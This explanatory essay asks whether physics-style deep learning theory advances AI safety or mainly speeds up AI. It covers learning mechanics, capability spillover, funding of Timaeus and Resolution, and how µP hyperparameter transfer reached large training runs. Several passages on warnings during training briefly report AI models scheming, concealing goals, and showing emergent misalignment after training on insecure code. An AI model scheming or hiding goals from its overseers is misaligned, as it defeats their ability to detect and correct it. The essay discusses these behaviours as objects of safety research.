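# Does physics-style deep learning theory help AI safety or speed up AI? How to judge a theory result or proposal

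## What physics-style deep learning theory studies

In deep learning, the method behind today's large AI systems, a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a program until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers in physics-style deep learning theory try to predict how this training will go, using the tools physicists apply to gases and magnets: averages over huge numbers of parts, exactly solvable simplified models, and laws found by measurement. Some researchers and funders support this work as AI safety research because they hope that understanding training will help people make AI systems safer. Its value to safety is disputed because its best-known practical results so far have made large models cheaper to train.

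### How a network trains

A neural network is a function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results, and outputs a simple transformation of the sum. The weights store nearly everything the network learns. Neurons form layers, and each layer feeds its outputs to the next. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it, and the network's depth is the number of layers.

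Training starts from random weights. A formula, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers on the training data. For a language model, a low loss means that it gave high probability to the words that really came next. Calculus supplies the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and the procedure moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

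new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

It then repeats this step many times. The number η is the learning rate. Training is slow if η is too small, and each step overshoots if it is too large. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so each step normally uses a small random sample, whose size is called the batch size. Settings that people choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, batch size, width and depth, are called hyperparameters. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in the run, and it grows with the number of weights and the amount of data.

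Choosing the settings is largely a matter of experience. Carleo, Cirac and colleagues (2019) noted in their review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* that practitioners relied on rules of thumb for this and that more theory would be welcome.

### From single weights to averages

Anyone with the code and the data can record every weight at every training step, but the record explains very little. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, which fill 700 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. With those numbers, a person can compute the model's output on any input but can't tell why the model produced it, because the individual weights are the wrong variables for that question.

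Physicists faced the same difficulty with a box of gas. They describe the gas by bulk quantities such as pressure and temperature rather than tracking every molecule, and a short formula, PV = nRT, relates these quantities. Its derivation assumes infinitely many particles, but it describes real, finite amounts of gas well. Physics-style theorists are betting that large networks also have a few bulk quantities that obey simple laws.

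*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, makes the fullest case for the bet. It calls the emerging theory "learning mechanics". The theory concerns the course of training, describes coarse statistics over many weights and examples, and has to make numerical predictions that an experiment could refute. The paper sorts the evidence into five bodies of work.

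### Five bodies of work

The plainest kind of result comes from models simple enough to solve on paper. Take a network of two layers with one neuron each and no nonlinear step, so that it just computes w₂w₁x. Train it with a squared-error loss on data where the right answer is s times x. Write a for the product w₂w₁. If the two weights start out equal and small, the inputs have unit variance and the steps are tiny, then

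da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve, with almost no progress at first, then a quick climb, then a plateau at the right answer. The early growth rate is 2s, so the curve for a strong pattern in the data (a large s) starts climbing well before the curve for a weak one. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that training a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear steps, reduces to many independent equations of this type, given simplified data and a suitable start. Such a network learns patterns one after another, strongest first. The derivation does not cover real networks, which are nonlinear, but Simon and colleagues point to experiments in which real networks also learn simple functions before complicated ones.

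Other theorists study networks in the limit of infinite width, where the quirks of individual neurons average out. How such a network learns depends on how fast the final layer's weights shrink as the width n grows. If they scale as 1/√n, each weight hardly moves during training, though the tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. The hidden layers keep their initial random features, and theorists call this regime "lazy". If they scale as 1/n, the weights have to move further to have the same effect, so the hidden layers adapt to the data. This is the "rich" regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from work by Lénaïc Chizat and others that shows the distinction in a small network, where 200 hidden neurons learn to imitate a network with three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three target directions. With a multiplier of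 30, the loss fell while the weights stayed almost where they were. The rich limit also led to maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width.

Researchers measured some regularities before anyone could derive them. The best-known are scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Another concerns the curvature of the loss during training. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ, each training step at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge. At a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is a curvature of 100. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small images, computing the gradient on the full dataset at each step. The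 steepest curvature of the loss rose to 2/η and hovered there, whichever learning rate they chose, although one would expect successful training to stay well below that limit. Later work showed that the curvature hovers because a real loss is not an exact bowl, and its finer shape pushes the oscillating weights back towards flatter regions. Why the curvature rises at all is still unexplained for realistic networks.

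Work on hyperparameters tries to disentangle their effects, for example by working out how the learning rate should change when the batch size doubles. Two small steps with gradients g₁ and g₂ and learning rate η move the weights by η(g₁ + g₂), provided the weights barely change in between. One step on the combined batch uses the average gradient, (g₁ + g₂)/2, so it needs a learning rate of 2η to move the weights by the same amount. Training therefore follows nearly the same path if the batch size and learning rate are doubled and the number of steps is halved. For adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's step during training and are common in language-model training, theorists have argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

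The last body of work covers behaviour that recurs across different systems. For example, diffusion models generate pictures by cleaning up random noise, and separately trained models with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. If the architecture makes so little difference, a theory may be able to leave much of it out. This work is the least settled of the five, because how much similarity researchers find between the insides of two networks depends heavily on how they measure it.

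### What an average leaves out

Older learning theory aimed to prove guarantees. Its best-known framework, PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), gives upper limits on a model's error that hold for any source of data, however unfavourable. These limits are usually too loose to explain how well neural networks perform. A large network can memorise completely random labels, so a guarantee that covers everything the network could fit has to allow for very poor results on new data. Physicists instead calculate the typical error and often get close to the measured one, but they have to make assumptions to do so. The thesis *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports the complaint that some of these calculations presuppose detailed knowledge of the process that generated the data, which nobody has for real text or images. Averages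 are also insufficient for safety, because a theory can predict the mean loss exactly while giving no information about the one input in a million on which a system does something dangerous.

Mechanistic interpretability is a separate field whose researchers look inside a single trained model for features (internal signals that stand for something recognisable) and for the circuits that combine them. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology, the study of a model's outward behaviour to psychology, and their own field, learning mechanics, to physics. They hope to help interpretability researchers, for instance with a mathematical definition of "feature", which does not yet exist, or an explanation of why circuits form during training. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response from the AI safety community, argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithms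 inside any particular network, let alone of auditing one. That seems right as a description of the theory's scope, and it matters to anyone who funds the theory expecting an inspection tool. Singular learning theory, a neighbouring programme, relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss and has closer ties to interpretability.

### Where the approach came from

In the 1980s, John Hopfield described a network memory using the mathematics of magnets, and Elizabeth Gardner applied statistical physics to the perceptron, a single-layer network. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) credits Gardner with starting a long line of exact results on how such models learn. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics recognised the connection between physics and neural networks. The early work peaked in the early 1990s and, according to Carleo and colleagues, had little influence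 on the people building systems. The infinite-width results came later, followed by a book, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Boris Hanin. It uses an effective theory, a description that keeps only the quantities that matter at the scale of interest. The book starts from the infinitely wide network, in the version whose features never change, and adds corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. The first correction is enough to restore feature learning. The size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is close to zero, the network behaves as if it had no depth, and when it is large, the signals become chaotic. Practical networks mostly fall in the small but nonzero range, where the theory works.

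Still, Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Imbue, the company where Simon works, announced the paper in *learning mechanics*, which attributes current training methods largely to intuition, folklore and trial and error. *Quick Paper Review* allows one notable exception, the rules for scaling hyperparameters, but adds that people could have found those by experiment or with simple toy models. So the dispute over whether theory helps safety or speeds up AI concerns the handful of results that did reach practice and any that may follow.

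### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the contribution that safety research makes to building more capable AI. A similar idea is "capabilities externalities", from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). The paper compares two models that both score higher than model A on some measure of safety. Model B is no more capable than A, while model C scores higher mainly because it is more capable in general. Since greater capability can help or harm, C's effect on overall safety is unclear, and the field would probably have developed C anyway. On this view, safety research should make systems safer than they would have become by default. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term "differential safety progress" for an advance in safety relative to general capability.

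Applied to theory, the question is whether money given to it as safety work buys more safety than speed.

One result can easily both help safety and speed up AI, because a theory of training connects the choices people make beforehand with the properties of the network they get. Those properties include how low the loss is and which of the many networks with equally low loss training produces. An engineer can use the curvature result above to work out how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable, and a safety researcher can use it as a clue to the kind of solution that training tends to find. Roberts and Yaida cite thermodynamics as a precedent, since it grew out of the wish to understand and improve steam engines and did both. Simon and colleagues likewise include reducing hyperparameter tuning and providing rigorous foundations for safety work among the goals of a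 single programme.

However, the theory is closer to being useful for speeding up AI than for safety. Every developer already tracks loss and wants to lower it, so developers can apply a theorem about loss directly to a training run. The safety use depends on how curvature affects the features a network learns, which the same paper describes as an open problem.

Spillover is not inevitable, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Detection tends to improve as models become more accurate, but researchers have also found methods that improve it with little change in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to report measurements of both the safety goal and general capability for every new method. This is easy enough for a detection method but harder for a theorem, which has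 no accuracy score and whose effects depend on who uses it and how.

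## The case for paying for it as safety research

A small circle of people makes three of the four main arguments for funding theory as safety work, and Simon and colleagues make the other. The circle includes Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. In 2026, Timaeus researchers and members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, started a non-profit called Resolution. Everyone making these four arguments works in the field they recommend, so their agreement counts for less than it would from outsiders.

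### Training data does not settle behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment requires a theory of what training produces. They reason from three premises to a conclusion:

- Two models can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations.
- Tests cannot cover every situation that a widely used model will meet.
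- Most current alignment methods work by choosing training data, which shapes the inside of a model only indirectly.
- Therefore, developers cannot be confident about new situations unless they understand which internal structures their data will produce.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the first premise. Suppose the training data are the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the right answers are also 1, 2 and 3. The rule y = x fits perfectly, and so does y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). On the input 10, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 514. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda for outside scientists, applies the same point to neural networks. Infinitely many functions match any training set, and a network's inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, optimizer and training schedule, determine which one it learns.

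Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist and now Resolution's, described a real case in a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, he and others at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions properly, but it would readily write racist poems.

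Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training may favour the wrong solution even when the data single out the right one. Suppose the intended solution has a lower loss than some shortcut, by Δ per example, but the shortcut is simpler by an amount k on the measure of complexity used in singular learning theory. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, will prefer the shortcut after n examples as long as, roughly,

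n / log n < k / Δ.

With Δ = 0.001 and k = 100, the learner favors the shortcut until it has seen about 1.4 million examples. Real training is not Bayesian inference, so this proves only that the problem is possible.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use an analogy with steam engines to argue against relying on trial and error. They admit that machine learning got this far with almost no theory of how networks generalise, and developers found today's alignment methods by experiment too. Hoogland tells the steam engine story at length in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers improved the early engines by tinkering, and ran them at higher and higher pressures. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Thermodynamics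 came decades later, and eventually physicists could also explain when mechanical systems suddenly break. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems and pressure tests to evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and thinks the deeper theory is still missing.

The history gives weaker support than this suggests. The committee's remedies came from experience with boilers, long before anyone had the theory. Engineers also learned from the science of heat that hotter engines at higher pressure would do more work for the same fuel, so the science didn't favour safety over power. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer a better precedent in nuclear reactors, which nobody could run safely without physics. But the dangerous quantity in a reactor is itself an average, the number of further fissions each fission triggers, and the chain reaction grows when it exceeds one. Nobody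 has found a comparable average that separates safe neural networks from dangerous ones.

Irving has a more direct reason to distrust trial and error. A developer who makes a mistake in capability training gets a weak model, notices, and tries again, but may not get a second attempt after a mistake in aligning a superhuman system. This would be true even if both kinds of training failed equally often, say 20% of the time. Irving also expects behaviour to change as systems pass human level, in ways that experiments on weaker models won't reveal. Others in the field expect good behaviour to carry over, and Irving recalls having this disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019. The necessity argument depends heavily on who is right, and no experiments on superintelligent systems exist to settle the question.

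If Irving is right, developers need to know how data shapes a model's internal structure, but a theory of averages may not explain that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues recommend research on mathematical foundations for interpretability and on how to choose data to produce particular structures. Rules for setting the learning rate or the width contribute little to either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

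A theory of present networks might also fail to fit later ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, already makes theory harder because the model's behaviour changes the data it learns from. A forum post, *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, defends the study of neural networks as a middle course. It argues that we can't safely assume future systems will resemble the language models of 2023, but that assuming only that they will be agents of some kind leaves researchers with almost nothing to work on. A commenter replied that an aligned network might design a successor that works on other principles, and that human values would have to survive that step as well.

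### Warnings during training

AISI also hopes that theory will let developers forecast when a model is likely to start scheming (working covertly against the people in charge of it), or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour. Developers could then step in before any harm was done and before paying for the rest of the run. This assumes that training can end in distinct kinds of outcome, that a few large-scale quantities distinguish them, that these quantities change before the behaviour does, and that developers can measure them cheaply during a run.

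Some theories of training do have such consequences. One example in the forum post is the quantization model of scaling, in which a network learns separate skills, the most useful ones first. If this model is right, a network is unlikely to suddenly acquire a simple, general core of intelligence late in training, as some people worry it will, because a small set of skills with such a large payoff would have come early. The post treats the model as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

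Average loss can still miss a dangerous failure on one input in a million. If each such failure adds 10 to the loss on its input, the average rises by 0.00001, too little to notice on a training curve. Yet a service answering 100 million similar requests a day would produce about 100 dangerous responses. If a model behaved badly only after release, its training loss would not rise at all. AISI itself warns that average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states.

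This objection is weaker for changes in a model's general character. Irving cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it also began to praise dictators. He favours the explanation that models learn correlations between human traits, so training on one trait also changes many others. Such a broad shift affects a large share of a model's answers, so a few well-chosen numbers might track it. This is only a hope so far, and AISI knows of no earlier work on whether any measurable statistic reveals a goal that a model is concealing.

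### Foundations for interpretability and regulation

Simon and colleagues make the more modest argument that a theory of training might show where each of the assumptions behind interpretability research holds. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal signals, that features and circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, that each matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler modules. These assumptions guide the search for mechanisms, but no one knows exactly when they hold. If a network stored some fact along a curve, for example, a tool that looked only for straight directions could miss part of it.

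They also point out that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. Regulators already use one of the field's large-scale quantities, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That count is a rough guide to a model's capabilities but doesn't indicate what the model will try to do, and a better theory could give regulators better quantities to use.

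Those quantities probably wouldn't cover what regulators most care about. Simon and colleagues concede that their theory will be "too low-level" to answer questions of meaning without help. To show the difficulty, they invite the reader to try writing a formula that tells cats from dogs using the brightness of each pixel, and defining deception is surely harder still. They therefore expect the theory to work alongside interpretability, whose researchers do study meaning. This is the most plausible role for physics-style theory in safety, but it makes the benefit less direct, because theorists have to improve interpretability, which then has to make some system safer.

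### Checking research done by AI

The newest argument is that theory will help people check alignment research done by AI systems. In its 2026 launch post, Resolution argues that AI systems can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, so they will soon be able to produce alignment research in bulk, and people will need ways to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because a computer or a mathematician can check a proof, whereas an experiment on today's models may show only that a method works today. Irving adds that correct proofs give AI systems a clear target to train on, which should make theory easier to automate than experimental work.

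The benefit depends on theory and experiment making different mistakes. Suppose one proposed method in ten works, and an experimental test passes 90% of the good methods and 20% of the bad ones. A third of the methods that pass will be good. If a theoretical test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the experiment's, 69% of the methods that pass both will be good. But if it passes exactly the same bad methods, the share stays at about a third.

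A proof also establishes only what follows from its definitions. An AI system could correctly prove a theorem about a model of training that leaves out whatever makes real training dangerous. Resolution acknowledges that its theories and proofs will be "toy", that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that experiments will still have to test the results. It aims to prove guarantees for alignment under simplifying assumptions about how training goes, not guarantees for neural networks.

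This argument is weaker for physics-style theory than for theory in general. Physicists typically derive results by approximation and check them by experiment, so there is often no proof to verify. Testing a precise numerical prediction can still show that an idea is false, but results are easiest to check mechanically in fields such as complexity theory, where researchers study protocols for AI systems to debate each other or supervise each other's work.

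### Whether alignment methods are capability methods

Hoogland says in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that "alignment techniques are capability techniques", meaning that developers use the same training procedures for both purposes and change only the data. Predicting the next word of internet text gives a model its general abilities, and predicting the next word of carefully chosen demonstrations makes it helpful and safe. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker for mathematics problems improves reasoning, and replacing the checker with human preferences gives the standard method for making a model behave as people want. Developers also have models write their own training data, both to improve the models' coding and to instil a written set of principles in them.

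If this is right, a funder can't avoid capability spillover by choosing to fund work on alignment training. Anyone who understood how data produces honesty would probably also know more about how data produces skill at programming. But a theory of how data shapes behaviour has a better chance of helping safety more than capability, because the two goals call for different data. The optimizer, the width and the learning rate serve whatever purpose the developer has, so a theory of these gives safety no particular advantage.

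Even if the claim is true, a result may help safety more than general capability, or the reverse. Developers can already measure programming skill with automatic tests, but they have no comparable test of whether a model will stay honest in situations nobody has tried. A theory that predicted both would fill a larger gap in safety. So it is still worth comparing progress in safety with progress in general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika ask. The claim also does not cover safety measures that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as monitoring its actions or restricting what it can access.

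### Timing and track record

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve their ten main open problems within a decade, and say building up to a theory of large language models will take considerable time. If both forecasts are right, the theory will come too late.

Irving answers that few people have tried to build a theory of alignment, so some useful results may need only shallow mathematics and could take six months or a year with AI doing much of the work. A proof that a popular method must fail would also be useful well before a complete theory exists, because it would give a reason to slow down. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to keep working on the theory with AI systems, not to be overtaken by them, and argue that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand. These replies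 make sense, but on Irving's timetable theorists won't finish in time without a large speed-up from automation, so the other arguments now depend on the one about checking AI research. Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work soon enough.

There is also the field's record, which is thin: theory has seldom driven progress in machine learning. That undercuts the hope for safety and the worry about spillover alike. Let S be the benefit if people use a theory to make AI safer and C the harm if they use it to speed up AI, and let p and q be the chances of each. The expected effect is

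pS − qC.

Someone who doubts that theory will ever matter should lower both p and q. If both fall by the same factor, the total shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. So the record is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but not to think that theory does harm.

However, the few successes that Simon and colleagues list are scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, new optimizers and data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples behind it. Only data attribution has an obvious safety use, so q looks larger than p so far. Irving would say that this record comes from a field where trial and error worked so well that nobody needed theory, and that alignment is different. That reply is fair if theory didn't matter because it was unnecessary, but if it failed because neural networks are too complicated for it, alignment researchers will have the same problem.

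### Who pays

Safety funders have supported this kind of work on a small scale for years. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $55,000 for two Johns Hopkins physicists, Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard, to study the principles of neural network training. The grant was part of its programme on risks from advanced AI. Kaplan also led a 2020 paper that set out scaling laws for language models, so the safety and capability sides of this research have been closely linked from early on.

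Timaeus began as a planned six-month project. According to Manifund's *when you donate can matter more than where*, it received its first $143,000 in August 2023 from regrantors, people who give away other donors' money through Manifund's website. It announced its launch that October and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that autumn. Those involved knew the research might also advance capabilities. On the project's Manifund page they promised a confidential assessment of how it might do so, and in its launch announcement Timaeus said it was seeking outside advice on the problem. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two further grants in January 2025, totalling $1,557,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended because the work might show how data and architecture determine the way models generalise.

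Funding then grew quickly. AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme launched in 2025 whose agenda includes learning theory. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, more than seventy times the Timaeus grants above combined. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for Resolution to pass on to others. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

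Only part of that money will go to deep learning theory. Resolution's launch post lists learning theory as one of five areas, alongside the supervision of AI by AI, game theory, models' personalities, and "heuristic arguments", which include methods for estimating the chance of very rare failures. An even split would give learning theory $32 million, but Irving says the areas need not be the same size. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics, which concerns how systems predict sequences, would share learning theory's portion with the rest of deep learning theory. Much of the budget will also pay for automation, whatever the research area.

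General science funders pay for similar research without any stated safety aim. In August 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private American funder of mathematics and basic science, launched a collaboration on the physics of learning, with 17 lead researchers, including Ménard. Such collaborations receive up to $2 million a year for four years and can be extended for three more, so this one could receive $14 million. Its purpose is to "understand and improve" how large networks learn, scale and reason, according to Harvard's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025). Lenka Zdeborová, one of the 17, also mentioned making AI more efficient, in Papageorgiou's *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI*.

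The foundation also supports the field through its Flatiron Institute, where three of the learning mechanics paper's fourteen authors work. Imbue paid for the retreat where the paper began. Physics-style theory would therefore continue without safety money. A safety funder who backs the same projects may mostly replace these funders' money, and will make more difference by paying for research on questions they have no particular reason to study, such as which training data lead a model to deceive.

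## How hyperparameter transfer went from theory to large training runs

Hyperparameter transfer is the clearest case so far of deep learning theory becoming a tool that companies use. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and training a very large network dozens of times to find a better value is too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) showed the problem on a small image classifier. Widening it from 256 to 8,192 units per layer changed the best learning rate by about a factor of ten, and the narrow network's best value worked very badly in the wide one.

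Their solution was µP, the set of scaling rules that came out of the "rich" infinite-width limit. Greg Yang and Edward Hu had first derived µP to study how very wide networks learn features, and its use for saving compute came later. With µP, an engineer can search for good settings on a small proxy model, rescale them by a known factor, and use them on the large one.

### Why a wider network needs a smaller learning rate

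A unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the n outputs of the layer before it:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each x is about 1 or −1. The weights are random before training, so roughly half of the terms are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. If each weight has typical size σ, the sum has typical size σ√n, just as someone who takes n random steps left or right usually ends up about √n steps from the start. To keep h at about 1, engineers set σ to 1/√n, which means a variance of 1/n, and standard software already does this.

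The changes that training makes to the weights do not cancel. Suppose the loss would fall if h were larger. The gradient then pushes w₁ up if x₁ is positive and down if x₁ is negative, and does the same for every other weight, so every term in the sum grows. Adam, an adaptive optimizer, also divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so each weight moves by roughly η however large or small its gradient is. On the same input, one step changes h by about

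η|x₁| + η|x₂| + … + η|xₙ| ≈ ηn.

So the random part of the sum grows like √n and the learned part like n. The central rule of µP is that η must shrink as 1/n to keep the learned part steady as the network gets wider.

Suppose a hidden layer of width 256 trains well with a learning rate of 0.01. By the estimate above, one step changes h by 0.01 × 256 = 2.56. At width 4,096, the same learning rate would change h by about 41, which would wreck whatever the layer computed before. Because the new layer is 16 times wider, µP divides the learning rate by 16, to 0.000625, which brings the change back to 2.56. A real step changes h by less, because updates line up only partly with later inputs, but the factor of 16 is the same as long as the degree of alignment doesn't depend on width.

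The input layer of a language model is an embedding table, which holds a list of n numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model looks up the current token's list without adding anything up across the width, so the embedding layer can keep the same learning rate at every width.

The output layer adds up n terms, so its learning rate falls as 1/n. It also needs smaller initial weights than usual. Training changes the hidden units in the direction set by the output weights, so the effects of these changes on the output all have the same sign and their total grows like n. Only output weights of size 1/n, with variance 1/n², keep that total steady as n grows. Standard practice uses a variance of 1/n for this layer and a single learning rate for the whole network.

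| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate under Adam | Rate at width 4,096 if 0.01 worked at width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embedding) | same at every width | same at every width | 0.01 |
| Hidden | 1/n | proportional to 1/n | 0.000625 |
| Output | 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | 0.000625 |

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, need one more change. Their attention step compares two vectors of length d by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Engineers normally divide the total by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors. Training makes the vectors line up, so µP divides by d instead. With plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's rescaling, the learning rate should instead be constant for the hidden layers and proportional to n for the input layer.

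### The first tests

Five Microsoft researchers and five OpenAI researchers wrote *Tensor Programs V*. Their best-controlled experiment used a translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same tuning compute, they tried either five settings on the model itself or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide, then transferred the copy's best settings to the full model. They repeated each search 25 times. Median scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, were close, at 35.33 for transfer and 35.00 for direct tuning. But direct tuning produced poor results more often. Its worst quarter of searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for transfer. When the researchers copied the settings without µP, training diverged. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a plain-language account of the work, estimates that transfer reduced tuning compute on this task by about a factor of ten.

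They then tuned BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The new settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for published settings that other engineers had already tuned.

The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the full model. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. According to *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the longer version of the paper, the resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model that the team retrained with GPT-3's original settings. Across all the evaluations, the tuned model did about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

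The paper discloses two flaws in this comparison. The retrained baseline used a different type of attention by mistake. The team also switched the µP model to 32-bit arithmetic because numerical problems kept making it diverge, while the baseline used 16-bit. Either difference could account for some of the gain. The µP model also did worse on at least one test, guessing the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples (74.7% against 77.1%). So the experiment is good evidence that settings from a tiny model can train a large one well, but weaker evidence that µP makes a model as good as one twice its size.

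### Who uses it

Some developers have documented their use of µP. Others have left clues, and for the rest there are only rumours.

The AI chip company Cerebras published the first detailed account from outside the original team. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Only a second set of five models used µP, and the largest of these had 2.7 billion parameters, although some later accounts say Cerebras tested it at 13 billion. Cerebras tuned hyperparameters on a 40-million-parameter proxy model and used the same base learning rate, 0.006, for all five. The µP models' loss was on average 0.43% below the trend for the standard models. Their results also fell much closer to a smooth curve, with a scatter of 0.04% compared with 0.66%.

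The smoothness is useful in itself because it lets developers predict a large model's loss from small ones. But Dey and colleagues measured a scatter of about 0.35% between runs that differed only in their random seeds. The scatter of 0.04% across five models is much smaller, so the smoothness was probably partly luck. The µP models had a lower loss than their standard counterparts at only three of the five sizes, and at 2.7 billion parameters the standard model had the lower loss.

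Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, also announced in *In awe at the scale of these tensors* that it had added a variant called u-µP to its official code for large-scale training. It developed u-µP with the chip maker Graphcore. This variant also keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size, so most of the arithmetic can run at 8-bit precision, which takes less compute.

OpenAI probably used µP or something close to it for GPT-4, but the evidence is indirect. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the training method, but it explains that extensive tuning at full size was not feasible, so the company developed "optimization methods" that behave predictably from small models to large ones. Its reference list includes *Tensor Programs V*, although the text never cites it. OpenAI staff had also helped write that paper and had tested µP on GPT-3.

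Yang and Igor Babuschkin, who both co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, were among xAI's founders. The evidence about xAI comes from code and settings for its models. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, includes code for Grok-1 that multiplies the embeddings by 78.38 and the outputs by 0.577. The first number is the square root of the model's width, which is 6,144 according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Grok-2 has a width of 8,192, and its settings on Hugging Face include multipliers of 0.5 and 90.51, which is the square root of 8,192.

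The embedding multiplier is weak evidence that xAI used µP, because fairseq, an older software toolkit, also multiplied embeddings by the square root of the width. The output multiplier is better evidence, because both of its values equal √(2,048/n), where n is the width. It therefore shrinks as 1/√n from a base width of 2,048. Grok-1 uses the same table for its input and output layers. If the table's entries start with a variance of 1/n, multiplying them by √n keeps the size of the inputs constant as the width grows, and multiplying them by a constant over √n gives output weights with a variance proportional to 1/n². These are the µP rules for the two layers. The released files don't show how xAI set the initial weights or the learning rates, so its use of µP is still an inference, though a strong one.

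Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes MetaP, a technique for setting each layer's learning rate and initialization scale, and reports that the chosen values transfer across batch size, width, depth and amount of training data. The name and description suggest that MetaP derives from µP, but Meta has not explained how MetaP works or where it came from.

Researchers also pass on rumours that several other leading labs use µP on much larger models, but nobody has documented this, so the rumours should count for very little. There is also reason to doubt that use was universal, at least early on. Cerebras' 2024 *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* attributes slow adoption to the difficulty of the mathematics and of implementing the rules correctly. Microsoft had already released a software package because people made mistakes when they wrote the code from scratch.

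### Deeper networks and mixtures of experts

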